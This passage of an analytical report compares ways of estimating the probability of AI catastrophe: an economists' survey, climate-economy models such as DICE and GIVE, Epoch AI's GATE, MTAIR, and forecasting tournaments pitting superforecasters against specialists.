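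Each participant assigned probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030. On average, economists gave 39% to the slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant. They gave 47% to the moderate one, in which it can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days, and 14% to the rapid one, in which it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The participants then forecast the economy overall and in each scenario. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in the five years to 2030, and 3.3% if the rapid scenario occurred.

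To find out what drives the spread of forecasts, the researchers used the law of total variance. If Y is an outcome such as growth and S is the scenario, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the spread that would remain if everyone knew which scenario had come true. The second is the spread due to differences in average growth between scenarios. The researchers split each term again, into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the differences between forecasters. Large differences between forecasters in the first term mean that they disagree about what AI of a given ability will do to the economy, and large differences in the second mean that they disagree about the pace of AI progress.

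| Economists' forecasts | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement about AI's effects | Disagreement about AI's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 85.7% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
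| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. About 98% of the disagreement between economists about growth in 2030 is over what AI will do, and about 2% is over how fast it will improve.

The economists disagreed about the pace. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median economist expects growth to be less than one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than overall, so raising the scenario's probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to expected growth. The economists' growth forecasts within the rapid scenario varied much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

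This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, whom the researchers quote as saying that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". The researchers concede that their sample may lack people with the most extreme expectations of AI progress. If two people expect technologies so different that none of the three scenarios fits both, disagreement about the pace of progress could easily matter more than disagreement about economics. The scenarios also combine mental and physical abilities, so two economists who both imagine the rapid scenario might picture different machines, and the calculation would count part of that difference as disagreement about economics.

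The calculation also has to combine the slow and moderate scenarios into one, because the researchers asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for the forecasts overall. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, they disagree about the pace, but the method counts their difference as disagreement about effects. The resulting error is probably small. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are 2.0% and 2.6%, which suggests that it accounts for one or two percent of the total variance, out of the 16%.

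### Whether any part dominates

Open Philanthropy funded all three of these studies, and several of the same researchers worked on both the adversarial collaboration and the economic survey, so their findings are not fully independent. In all three, participants disagreed less about whether highly capable AI will arrive than about what will happen if it does.

The pace of progress may still matter. The groups in the adversarial collaboration agreed about AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work, but one of their main disagreements was how long it would then take to reach AI far beyond humans in every relevant area. A researcher who could settle that question would shift both groups more than one who could predict the next few years of progress.

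If any one of Carlsmith's premises dominates, it is the fifth. His probability for it is eight times the superforecasters', and his total is about 25 times theirs. But the fifth premise spans the most fields, so no specialist could settle it alone. A computer security expert might convince the official that AI systems can't take power by hacking, but the other ways of taking power would remain. If she thinks a quarter of the premise's 40% depends on hacking, accepting the expert's view lowers the premise to 30% and the total from 5.1% to 3.9%.

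## What climate models that join science and economics achieved

People who study climate change largely agree on how the parts of their question fit together. Their main tool is the integrated assessment model, a set of equations that links knowledge from several fields in one consistent framework. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the economist William Nordhaus developed around 1990 and has since revised several times. He later shared a Nobel prize in economics for this work. If building such a model can make someone an expert on a question that spans many fields, Nordhaus is the obvious candidate.

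### How DICE works

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version, DICE-2023. It represents the world as a single economy that produces one good, and moves forward in steps of five years. In each step the calculation goes round a loop:

1. **Output.** The number of workers, the stock of capital and the state of technology determine how much the world produces.
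2. **Emissions.** Output multiplied by the emissions per unit of output gives the greenhouse gases released, minus whatever share climate policy prevents.
3. **Concentration.** Land and oceans absorb part of the carbon dioxide, and the rest stays in the air. They absorb a smaller share as total emissions grow.
4. **Temperature.** Each doubling of the concentration eventually warms the world by 3 °C, after a delay while the oceans heat up.
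5. **Damage.** Warming destroys a share of output.
6. **Back to output.** People consume some of what remains, invest some and spend some on cutting emissions. If they invest less, the next step starts with less capital.

A computer then finds the path of investment and emission cuts that maximizes people's total well-being over time, with less weight given to later generations.

The fifth step is where climate science meets economics. In the working paper that preceded the article, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) print its formula with the coefficient:

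Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Here T is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius, and Ω is the fraction of output lost. At 3 °C, T² is 9, so the loss is 0.0312, or about 3.1% of output. The same formula gives 0.8% at 1.5 °C and 12.5% at 6 °C.

Of the loss at 3 °C of warming, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies of particular kinds of damage, and 1.0 comes from a study of tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly. Barrage and Nordhaus added the last 0.5, about a sixth of the total, as their own judgment of the effects that nobody has measured reliably. They also put a "warning label" on using the formula for large temperature increases, because they fitted it to estimates for warming of 1 to 4 °C.

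Governments mostly use such models to find the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, expressed as a sum of money today. DICE-2023 gives $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020.

### Nordhaus's survey of two kinds of specialist

Nordhaus could condense the physical steps from larger climate models, but he had much less evidence about damage. In the early 1990s he interviewed 19 natural and social scientists in depth, presenting them with scenarios and asking for subjective probabilities of the economic impact. Their estimates, reported in *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994), varied enormously. They also differed enormously between disciplines, particularly between mainstream economists and natural scientists.

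Both groups were answering a question outside their own field. An ecologist may know which crops and fisheries would fail in a warmer world, but not how easily farmers and traders would find substitutes. An economist knows more about substitutes but may have little idea how many things would fail at once. They may also disagree about what counts as a loss, since a species can disappear without affecting anyone's income. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises similarly link what AI systems do to what happens to society.

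Averaging the answers would not have solved the problem. If ten economists had each said 1% and nine natural scientists had each said 20%, the average would have been 10%, which none of the 19 believed. Roughgarden and Schneider, in *Climate Change Policy*, instead ran a version of the calculation with the full range of damage estimates, including the outliers. They note that earlier studies that allowed for this uncertainty typically found that larger emission cuts were worthwhile.

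### Pindyck's criticism

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks the whole approach is a mistake. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, answers his own title with "Very little". He calls the models close to useless for analysing policy, for three reasons:

- modellers choose some inputs arbitrarily, although these inputs have huge effects on the result;
- their descriptions of damage have no foundation in theory or evidence;
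- the models reveal nothing about the possibility of a catastrophic outcome, which he considers the most important influence on the social cost of carbon.

His main example of an arbitrary input is the discount rate, which determines how much less a loss counts for each year it lies in the future. A loss of $1,000 in a hundred years counts as about $370 today at a rate of 1%, and as about $8 at 5%. DICE-2023 gives a social cost of carbon of $485 at a rate of 1% and $32 at 5%. The damage estimate also matters, though less. When Barrage and Nordhaus tried an alternative estimate in which 3 °C of warming costs 9% of output, about three times their own figure, the social cost of carbon rose from $66 to $124.

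Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, adds that the models create an illusion of precision that can "fool policy-makers". Some modellers had suggested assigning probabilities to a range of values for each unknown input and running the model many times. Pindyck argues that this would not help, because if nobody knows how damage depends on temperature, the probabilities are guesses too.

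Pindyck would abandon the models and average experts' opinions on the social cost of carbon. This is more transparent, but it has the same problem Nordhaus met in 1994, because the answer would depend on the mix of economists and natural scientists who took part.

His complaint about catastrophe is somewhat weaker than it was in 2013, because DICE now includes an allowance for tipping points. But that allowance is a steady loss of 1% of output, which is a poor description of a small chance that civilisation collapses. DICE is therefore of little use to anyone worried mainly about collapse.

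### The case for the models

Barrage and Nordhaus concede much of this. They call damage one of the thorniest issues in the subject and say that small models have major shortcomings. But they argue that nobody could build an exact replica of the world, and that a simple model that clearly shows, for example, how consumption today trades off against consumption later is often more useful than extra detail. Their equations also force a forecaster to be consistent, so she can't assume fast economic growth when she estimates people's incomes and slow growth when she estimates emissions.

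A model also makes assumptions visible, so that other people can change them. Climate Interactive's *Economic Damage Function* (2023) describes a public website where users choose between several published damage functions and compare the losses. Barrage and Nordhaus found that several recent models gave quite similar estimates of the social cost of carbon when compared at the same discount rate. Without a model that shows their assumptions, two advisers who recommend $32 and $485 might argue for years about climate science, although they could agree on all of it.

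Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, found that a relatively small network of authors dominates the literature on the social cost of carbon, and that biases in what people publish and cite may have pushed estimates up. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that the shared answer is right than it would be if the estimates were independent.

Pindyck and the modellers disagree partly because they have different uses of the models in mind. Pindyck's criticism is strongest against a government that treats the $66 figure as a measurement. But a model does help a government see which assumption its advisers disagree about, and Pindyck's criticism depended on modellers having stated their assumptions.

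### What the 1992 model got right

The 2023 working paper on DICE compares the first version's projections for 2015 with the current version's figures.

| 2015 | Projected by the 1992 model | Figure in the 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 399 | 402 |
| Warming (°C) | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| Industrial emissions (billion tonnes a year) | 42.3 | 36.5 |
| World output (trillions of 2019 dollars) | 41.9 | 118.3 |

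The projections of concentration and temperature were very accurate. The projected concentration was right even though the projected emissions were too high, so some errors probably cancelled out. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of the output projections "a complete disaster". A major part of the error in output comes from a change in how economists convert currencies, and the rest comes from growth forecasts that were too low.

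Nordhaus is an economist, but his model was most accurate on the physics and least accurate on the economy. The physical parts of the model rest on measurements and on laws that don't change in response to what people learn about them. The table doesn't show whether the damage formula is accurate, because nobody has yet seen what 3 °C of warming does to a modern economy.

### New modules from specialists

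In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that the models behind the official US estimate of the social cost of carbon had not kept up with research, and recommended improvements to each step. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues carried out the short-term recommendations in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022). The 24 authors included economists, statisticians and environmental researchers. They built a new model, GIVE, from recent work on population, economic growth, emissions, climate, sea level and four kinds of damage, and ran it 10,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs. Their average estimate was $185 per tonne of CO2. They also showed how much each change contributed to the increase over an older version of DICE.

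| Version | Social cost of carbon | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 version | $44 | |
| With new climate, population, growth and emissions modules, and a 3% discount rate | $59 | $15 |
| With new damage functions as well | $80 | $21 |
| With a 2% discount rate as well | $185 | $105 |

The lower discount rate in the last row accounts for 74% of the increase in dollars. That share depends on the order of the changes, because a lower discount rate makes every kind of future damage count for more. In proportional terms, the first two changes each raised the figure by about a third, while the lower discount rate more than doubled it, which is still more than the other two combined.

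The specialists who rebuilt the physical modules therefore had the smallest effect. The dominant input, the discount rate, depends partly on economics, because economists observe interest rates, and partly on moral philosophy, because it includes a judgment about how much the well-being of later generations should count. Tol, who pooled estimates from many studies, also found that assumptions about discounting mattered more than the total impact of 2.5 °C of warming. An official using the model would have had more reason to question the people who chose the discount rate than the climate scientists.

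Of the four kinds of damage, deaths caused by changes in temperature contributed $90 and agriculture $84. Sea-level rise contributed only $2, partly because the model assumes that coastal regions adapt optimally. The agriculture figure is the least certain, with a 90% range from a benefit of $23 to a cost of $263. Researchers can also test one module at a time. *The mortality cost of carbon* added temperature-related deaths to DICE and kept everything else the same, so any change in the result came from the deaths.

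By 2022 the US government had used a social cost of carbon in more than 60 major regulations, including standards for appliances, vehicles and power plants. The most commonly cited value was $51. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that set the official value and withdrew its estimates. Governments can examine a model's assumptions when they are laid out, but they can still reject its results.

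### GATE

The closest counterpart for AI is *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its three modules also form a loop. In the first, investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the second, more effective compute lets AI systems do a larger share of the tasks that people do at work. The third calculates the economy's resulting output, some of which is reinvested in AI. As in DICE, a computer finds the path of investment that gives people the most consumption over time.

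Epoch AI wants its model to help economists understand how companies develop AI, and to help AI researchers understand how investment responds to progress. Epoch AI claims that the model assesses AI's economic impact more comprehensively than a single discipline could, and describes the model as an initial step.

Epoch AI also lists many things its model omits. The model doesn't account for a possible shortage of training data or for competition between AI companies, although competition is one of the main reasons people expect firms to deploy unsafe systems. It also leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, partly because that effect can make growth accelerate without limit, which the method can't easily handle. Epoch AI warns that the results may be too conservative. The climate panel made a similar choice in its 2007 sea-level projections, which left out the ice flow it could not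 model.

The biggest difference from DICE is that *GATE* has no damage step. Workers may lose their jobs in some versions, but no equation allows for people losing control of AI systems, for misuse, or for extinction. A user can simulate a legal limit on the size of training runs, but in the basic version the limit can never look worthwhile, because the planner has already chosen the path with the most consumption. Leaving out damage isn't a mistake in a model of economic growth, but it would be if a government used the model to decide whether limits on AI are worth their cost.

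Adding a damage step would be mathematically easy. A modeller could include a number h, the chance of catastrophe each year at a given level of automation, and let h rise as AI systems take over more tasks. But she would need a value for h, and that is nearly the answer the official wanted. If she sets h at 0.1% a year for 50 years, the total chance of catastrophe is about 5%. If she sets it at 1% a year, the total is about 39%.

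### MTAIR

An earlier project did put catastrophe at the centre. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is the summary report of an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risks from AI. It extended a diagram by two researchers, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The team reviewed the literature and consulted experts, and different members drew different parts of the map:

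- what analogies, such as human evolution, suggest about machine intelligence;
- the possible paths to highly capable machines, and how fast their abilities might then grow;
- whether training would produce systems with goals of their own;
- whether safety research could help;
- the ways that people might lose control, suddenly or gradually.

An arrow between two hypotheses shows that one depends on the other. Specialists working separately tend to miss these links. The team built a first version in software that accepts probabilities, and planned to ask experts for them. Users could also enter their own.

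The team claims less than Epoch AI does. It hopes that presenting scattered arguments together will improve discussion. The map could help the official see which hypotheses Carlsmith disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about, and which of those affect several others. But it doesn't give her a way to decide who is right.

### Whether modellers are experts on the whole

Running a model takes little expertise. According to the 2023 working paper, an ordinary but expensive computer can run 11 DICE scenarios, each covering 500 years, in 12 seconds. Anyone can change a damage function on Climate Interactive's website. Someone who does this for an afternoon will learn which inputs matter, but not what those inputs should be.

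Building one of these models teaches much more. Nordhaus has had to learn enough climate science to condense it, and has spent more than thirty years finding out how each part of his model affects the rest. In Hardwig's chain of five people, he would be D, who connects what the others have found. He is an expert, by any of the definitions in this report, on how the social cost of carbon depends on its components.

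That does not amount to expertise on the social cost of carbon itself, if an expert must be able to answer the question reliably. Barrage and Nordhaus's estimates range from $32 to $485, depending on a choice that no climate measurement can settle, and to estimate damages they still have to reconcile the differing views of economists and natural scientists that Nordhaus found in 1994.

Three of the links in DICE, from emissions to temperature, rest on physics that had a good record by 2015, but no link in the argument about AI catastrophe has a comparable record. Epoch AI could start to build one, because *GATE*'s projections of investment and automation can be compared with events within a few years. If the projections prove accurate, its modellers will deserve more trust on Carlsmith's first two premises. Their success would be weak evidence about the fourth and fifth, just as Nordhaus's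 accurate projection of the 2015 temperature is weak evidence that 3 °C of warming will reduce output by 3.1%.

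## Whether generalists judge better than specialists

Epoch AI can check *GATE*'s projections against events, and researchers have checked people's forecasts this way since the 1980s. Several have scored specialists and generalists on the same questions. "Generalist" meant an expert answering questions outside her own field in the earliest of these studies, and usually a superforecaster in later ones.

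### Foxes, hedgehogs and simple rules

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. By 2003 they had made more than 82,000 forecasts. For a typical question, they gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock asked them about regions both within and outside their specialities.

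The specialists predicted no better than experts from other fields. Both did better than undergraduates who had read short briefings, so some knowledge helped, but knowledge beyond roughly that of a careful reader of a good newspaper did not. Simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of the recent trend beat nearly everyone. More complex statistical models did better still.

Tetlock found that how people thought affected their accuracy more than how much they knew. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust them all. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, perhaps because they knew enough to build a convincing story for whatever they already expected.

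This result might worry anyone who thinks a single component decides the probability of AI catastrophe. It counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, but also against critics who expect slow adoption alone to prevent catastrophe. However, it is only a tendency, found among people who forecast politics. Machine-learning researchers find out quickly whether an experiment worked, so their knowledge may be more useful on technical questions.

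In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and several colleagues tested much longer forecasts, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So a specialist's advantage can last for decades, but it depends on the subject, and nobody has a similar test for AI.

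### The claim about intelligence analysts

Superforecasters are famous partly because of a claim that they were about 30% more accurate than American intelligence analysts with access to classified information. If that were right, generalists would have outperformed specialists who also had secret evidence.

The figure comes from *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market* (2015), by Seth Goldstein and co-authors. The paper compares the analysts' internal prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's best method. In the market, the price of a bet on an event served as the group's probability. The project's method combined volunteers' survey answers and then made the result more extreme.

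There are three problems with reading this as a victory for superforecasters:

- The project's figure combined answers from its whole pool of volunteers. Good Judgment has confirmed that the pool did not consist of superforecasters alone.
- The two sides combined their forecasts differently. When the project's volunteers also traded on a market, they did only slightly better than the analysts, so much of the 30% seems to come from the arithmetic.
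- The questions ranged widely, so most of the analysts who traded on any one of them were probably not specialists in it.

Markets also need many traders to work well, and secrecy limits how many people can join a classified market. The analysts might have done much better if someone had surveyed them and combined their answers using the project's method.

Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed the wider evidence that top forecasters beat the public, simple models and experts. They found good support for the first two claims and surprisingly little for the third, which is the one that makes people consult superforecasters about AI. Their review doesn't show that experts are better, because hardly anyone had run a fair comparison by 2022.

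### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October of that year. It had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. A summary of the AI results by the institute and Hadshar swaps the last two numbers, but it also reports answers from 88 superforecasters to one question, so there must have been more than 80.

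Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' conclusions. Everyone answered the questions about global catastrophe and extinction, along with some of 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as the cost of training an AI system. The institute paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. For long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting others' answers.

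The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The table gives each group's median probability that this happens by 2100. In the first three rows, the specialists are experts on that row's risk, and the last row covers all the experts.

| Cause of extinction | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural hazards, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |
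| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

The groups also disagreed about lesser catastrophes, which the institute defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Specialists put the probability of one caused by AI at 12%, compared with about 2% for superforecasters.

The third row shows that specialists don't give higher figures for everything. Scientists have estimates of how often large asteroids strike, so both groups could start from the same estimates. Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, found the same pattern in the answers on climate change and on how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies. The groups agreed where there was plenty of past data and disagreed about things that had never happened.

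Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or change the economy just as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

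### Why four months of argument moved nobody

Specialists and superforecasters did little to change each other's estimates, although the institute had hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a shared one. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

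Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was unusually worried about AI, blamed the format. He wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when a few central points of disagreement would have been better. He also noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as they did. He saw only a fraction of the participants, but if the other experts were similar, the tournament was a weak test of what AI specialists know.

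In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, other participants said that written messages to mostly anonymous teammates were a poor way to argue, and that replies often took more than a week. The 22 people in the institute's later adversarial collaboration had video calls, more time and fewer questions, but they converged only slightly, so better conversation would probably not have closed the gap.

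Both groups were also unusual samples. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement already worried about AI. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and people who find the subject strange or unimportant seem less likely to spend months on it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the median superforecaster who took part may be more worried than the median superforecaster overall.

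The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. The best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters put it at 0.088%, and the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. But the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity more than accuracy.

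Proven forecasters also disagree with one another, so an official who decided to trust them would still have to choose among them. In the summer of 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at about 30%, according to Alexander, while the tournament's superforecasters put it at 9%. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first. That figure isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2%, because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but the difference in definitions is unlikely to account for all of the gap.

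### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference the institute could not distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

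Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The totals are equal, but the results differ by subject. Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

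| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. All four results reflect the fact that language models improved much faster than people expected, so the evidence is closer to a single surprise, which would favour the specialists as guides to AI progress by a factor of between two and four. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1.

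Specialists' forecasts about climate technology were further off than superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

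The superforecasters expected less change than the specialists each time, which could explain both results. It helped them on technologies that developed slowly and hurt them on the one that developed fast. Starting from base rates tends to make forecasters expect less change. The questions also favored this habit, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why the no-change rule did so well. That rule would always give extinction a probability of zero, and it would be right every year until extinction happened.

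In 2024, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected a muddled outcome, with experts perhaps ahead on AI, and that it was "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of results would show who was right about the long run. The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. A link could still exist, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and a rough measure makes any real correlation look smaller. But an official couldn't settle the argument over extinction by adopting the views of the most accurate participants, because they held much the same range of views as the least accurate.

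### LEAP

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has collected forecasts about AI every month since June 2025. Its members include more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. It also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its experts are more eminent than those in the tournament, and many work directly on machine learning, which answers McCluskey's complaint.

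In the first three rounds, superforecasters and experts gave mostly similar answers, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The different kinds of expert hardly differed from one another. The institute compared them two at a time on many questions and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In 1994, Nordhaus found the opposite when he asked economists and natural scientists about climate damage. At least on the pace of AI and its near-term effects, we can predict little about a person's forecast from her discipline, although experts within each discipline disagree widely.

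The institute at first misreported one result, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI compresses years of research into days and outcompetes any human software engineer. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had come closest to that scenario. An expert whose best guess is that a quarter of the panel will choose it should answer 25%, however confident they are in that estimate. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will get 45% of the vote is different from giving her a 45% chance of winning, and her chance may be close to zero if nearly all the polls agree. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025.

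The mistake is easy to make whenever forecasters predict one another's opinions because the real outcome won't be known in time. It also leaves us without a figure that people might have used to measure how likely specialists think very fast progress is.

Most of LEAP's forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, so few can be scored yet. Those about AI's abilities already look too cautious. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated. The Forecasting Research Institute itself said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially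 underestimating progress.

The superforecasters no longer expect advanced AI later than the specialists do. In the 2022 tournament they expected it in 2060, and the AI experts expected it in 2046. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports LEAP's forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert expects this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definitions differ, and LEAP's is demanding, so we can't tell from these figures how far either group has moved.

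### AI systems as generalists

No person has read the literature of every field relevant to the probability of AI catastrophe, but large language models have been trained on much of it. In one sense, this makes them the broadest generalists available, and researchers have begun to score their forecasts too.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes a system that searches news articles, makes several forecasts and combines them. The system came close to the average forecast of people on competitive forecasting websites, and beat it in some settings. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani et al., 2024) is a continuing test that automatically generates new questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. In the first results, superforecasters clearly beat the best model.

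By October 2025 the gap had narrowed, and the Forecasting Research Institute projected that the best models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have since become much stronger at mathematics and programming, so people may no longer forecast better than they do.

If AI systems do overtake superforecasters, that would strengthen the case that breadth combined with good forecasting habits is enough for short-run questions, because the systems would have beaten career specialists without special access to unpublished evidence. But their record, like the superforecasters', would come from short-run questions, so it would be just as hard to extrapolate to 2070 or 2100.

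An AI model's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe would also be hard to count as a new opinion. A model learns from text that includes Carlsmith's report, the tournament's medians and thousands of arguments about p(doom), so its estimate may largely be a blend of theirs. Companies also train their models in what to say about sensitive subjects, including the danger posed by the companies' own products. Researchers could test for the effect of this training by asking models from several companies, and versions of one model from before and after the training.

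### Choosing between 3% and 0.38%

None of these studies scored anyone on a question that spans many fields. The tournament did ask such questions, about extinction, but nobody can score the answers. We can therefore learn a good deal from the results about judgment within fields, but almost nothing about the ability to combine them.

They do help with some of the components. The specialists deserve more weight on how quickly AI systems will gain abilities, although their forecasts were also too low. This bears on Carlsmith's first premise, but neither group has a record on his fourth and fifth. The superforecasters' better guesses about hydrogen and carbon capture are a slight reason to listen to them on how fast society adopts a technology, but those were only two questions.

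Combining forecasts also helped more than choosing the right kind of forecaster, which favours the median of a group over any individual. A famous scientist's p(doom) deserves less weight than the median of fifty people who have thought about the question, unless there is evidence that she is exceptional. The tournament offers no way to find such evidence for long-run risks.

Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris against assuming that the truth lies between the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, because both could be too high or both too low. The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An institute employee thought that the wording would sway the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

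Karger advises working through a decision with each figure and checking whether the conclusion changes. The economist Matt Clancy studied whether scientific research does more good than harm once its dangers are included, and his answer changed considerably depending on which group's forecasts he used.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he says so, the specialists will be favoured by nine to one, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will be favoured by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought it unlikely. Human survival to 2100 would be even weaker evidence, favouring the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast of extinction over the specialists' 3% by a factor of about 1.03.

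## Who could claim to know the probability of nuclear war

During the Cold War, people in many professions claimed to know how likely a nuclear war was. The answer depended on physics, military procedure, Soviet politics and how a few leaders would behave in a crisis, so this question also spanned many fields. No nuclear war happened, and people still disagree about whether the risk was low or the world was lucky.

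### Scientists

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had the first claim to know the probability of nuclear war, because they knew what the bomb could do to a city and had a good idea of how soon other countries could make one. After the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union would need 20 to 60 years. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel-winning chemist who had recently visited the country, thought it might need only three, according to Time's *World War III Preview*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. In the same article, Harold Urey, another Nobel-winning chemist, predicted that Americans would lose their liberties to a military dictatorship long before any bombs fell. Knowledge of science helped in predicting the Soviet bomb but not in predicting American politics.

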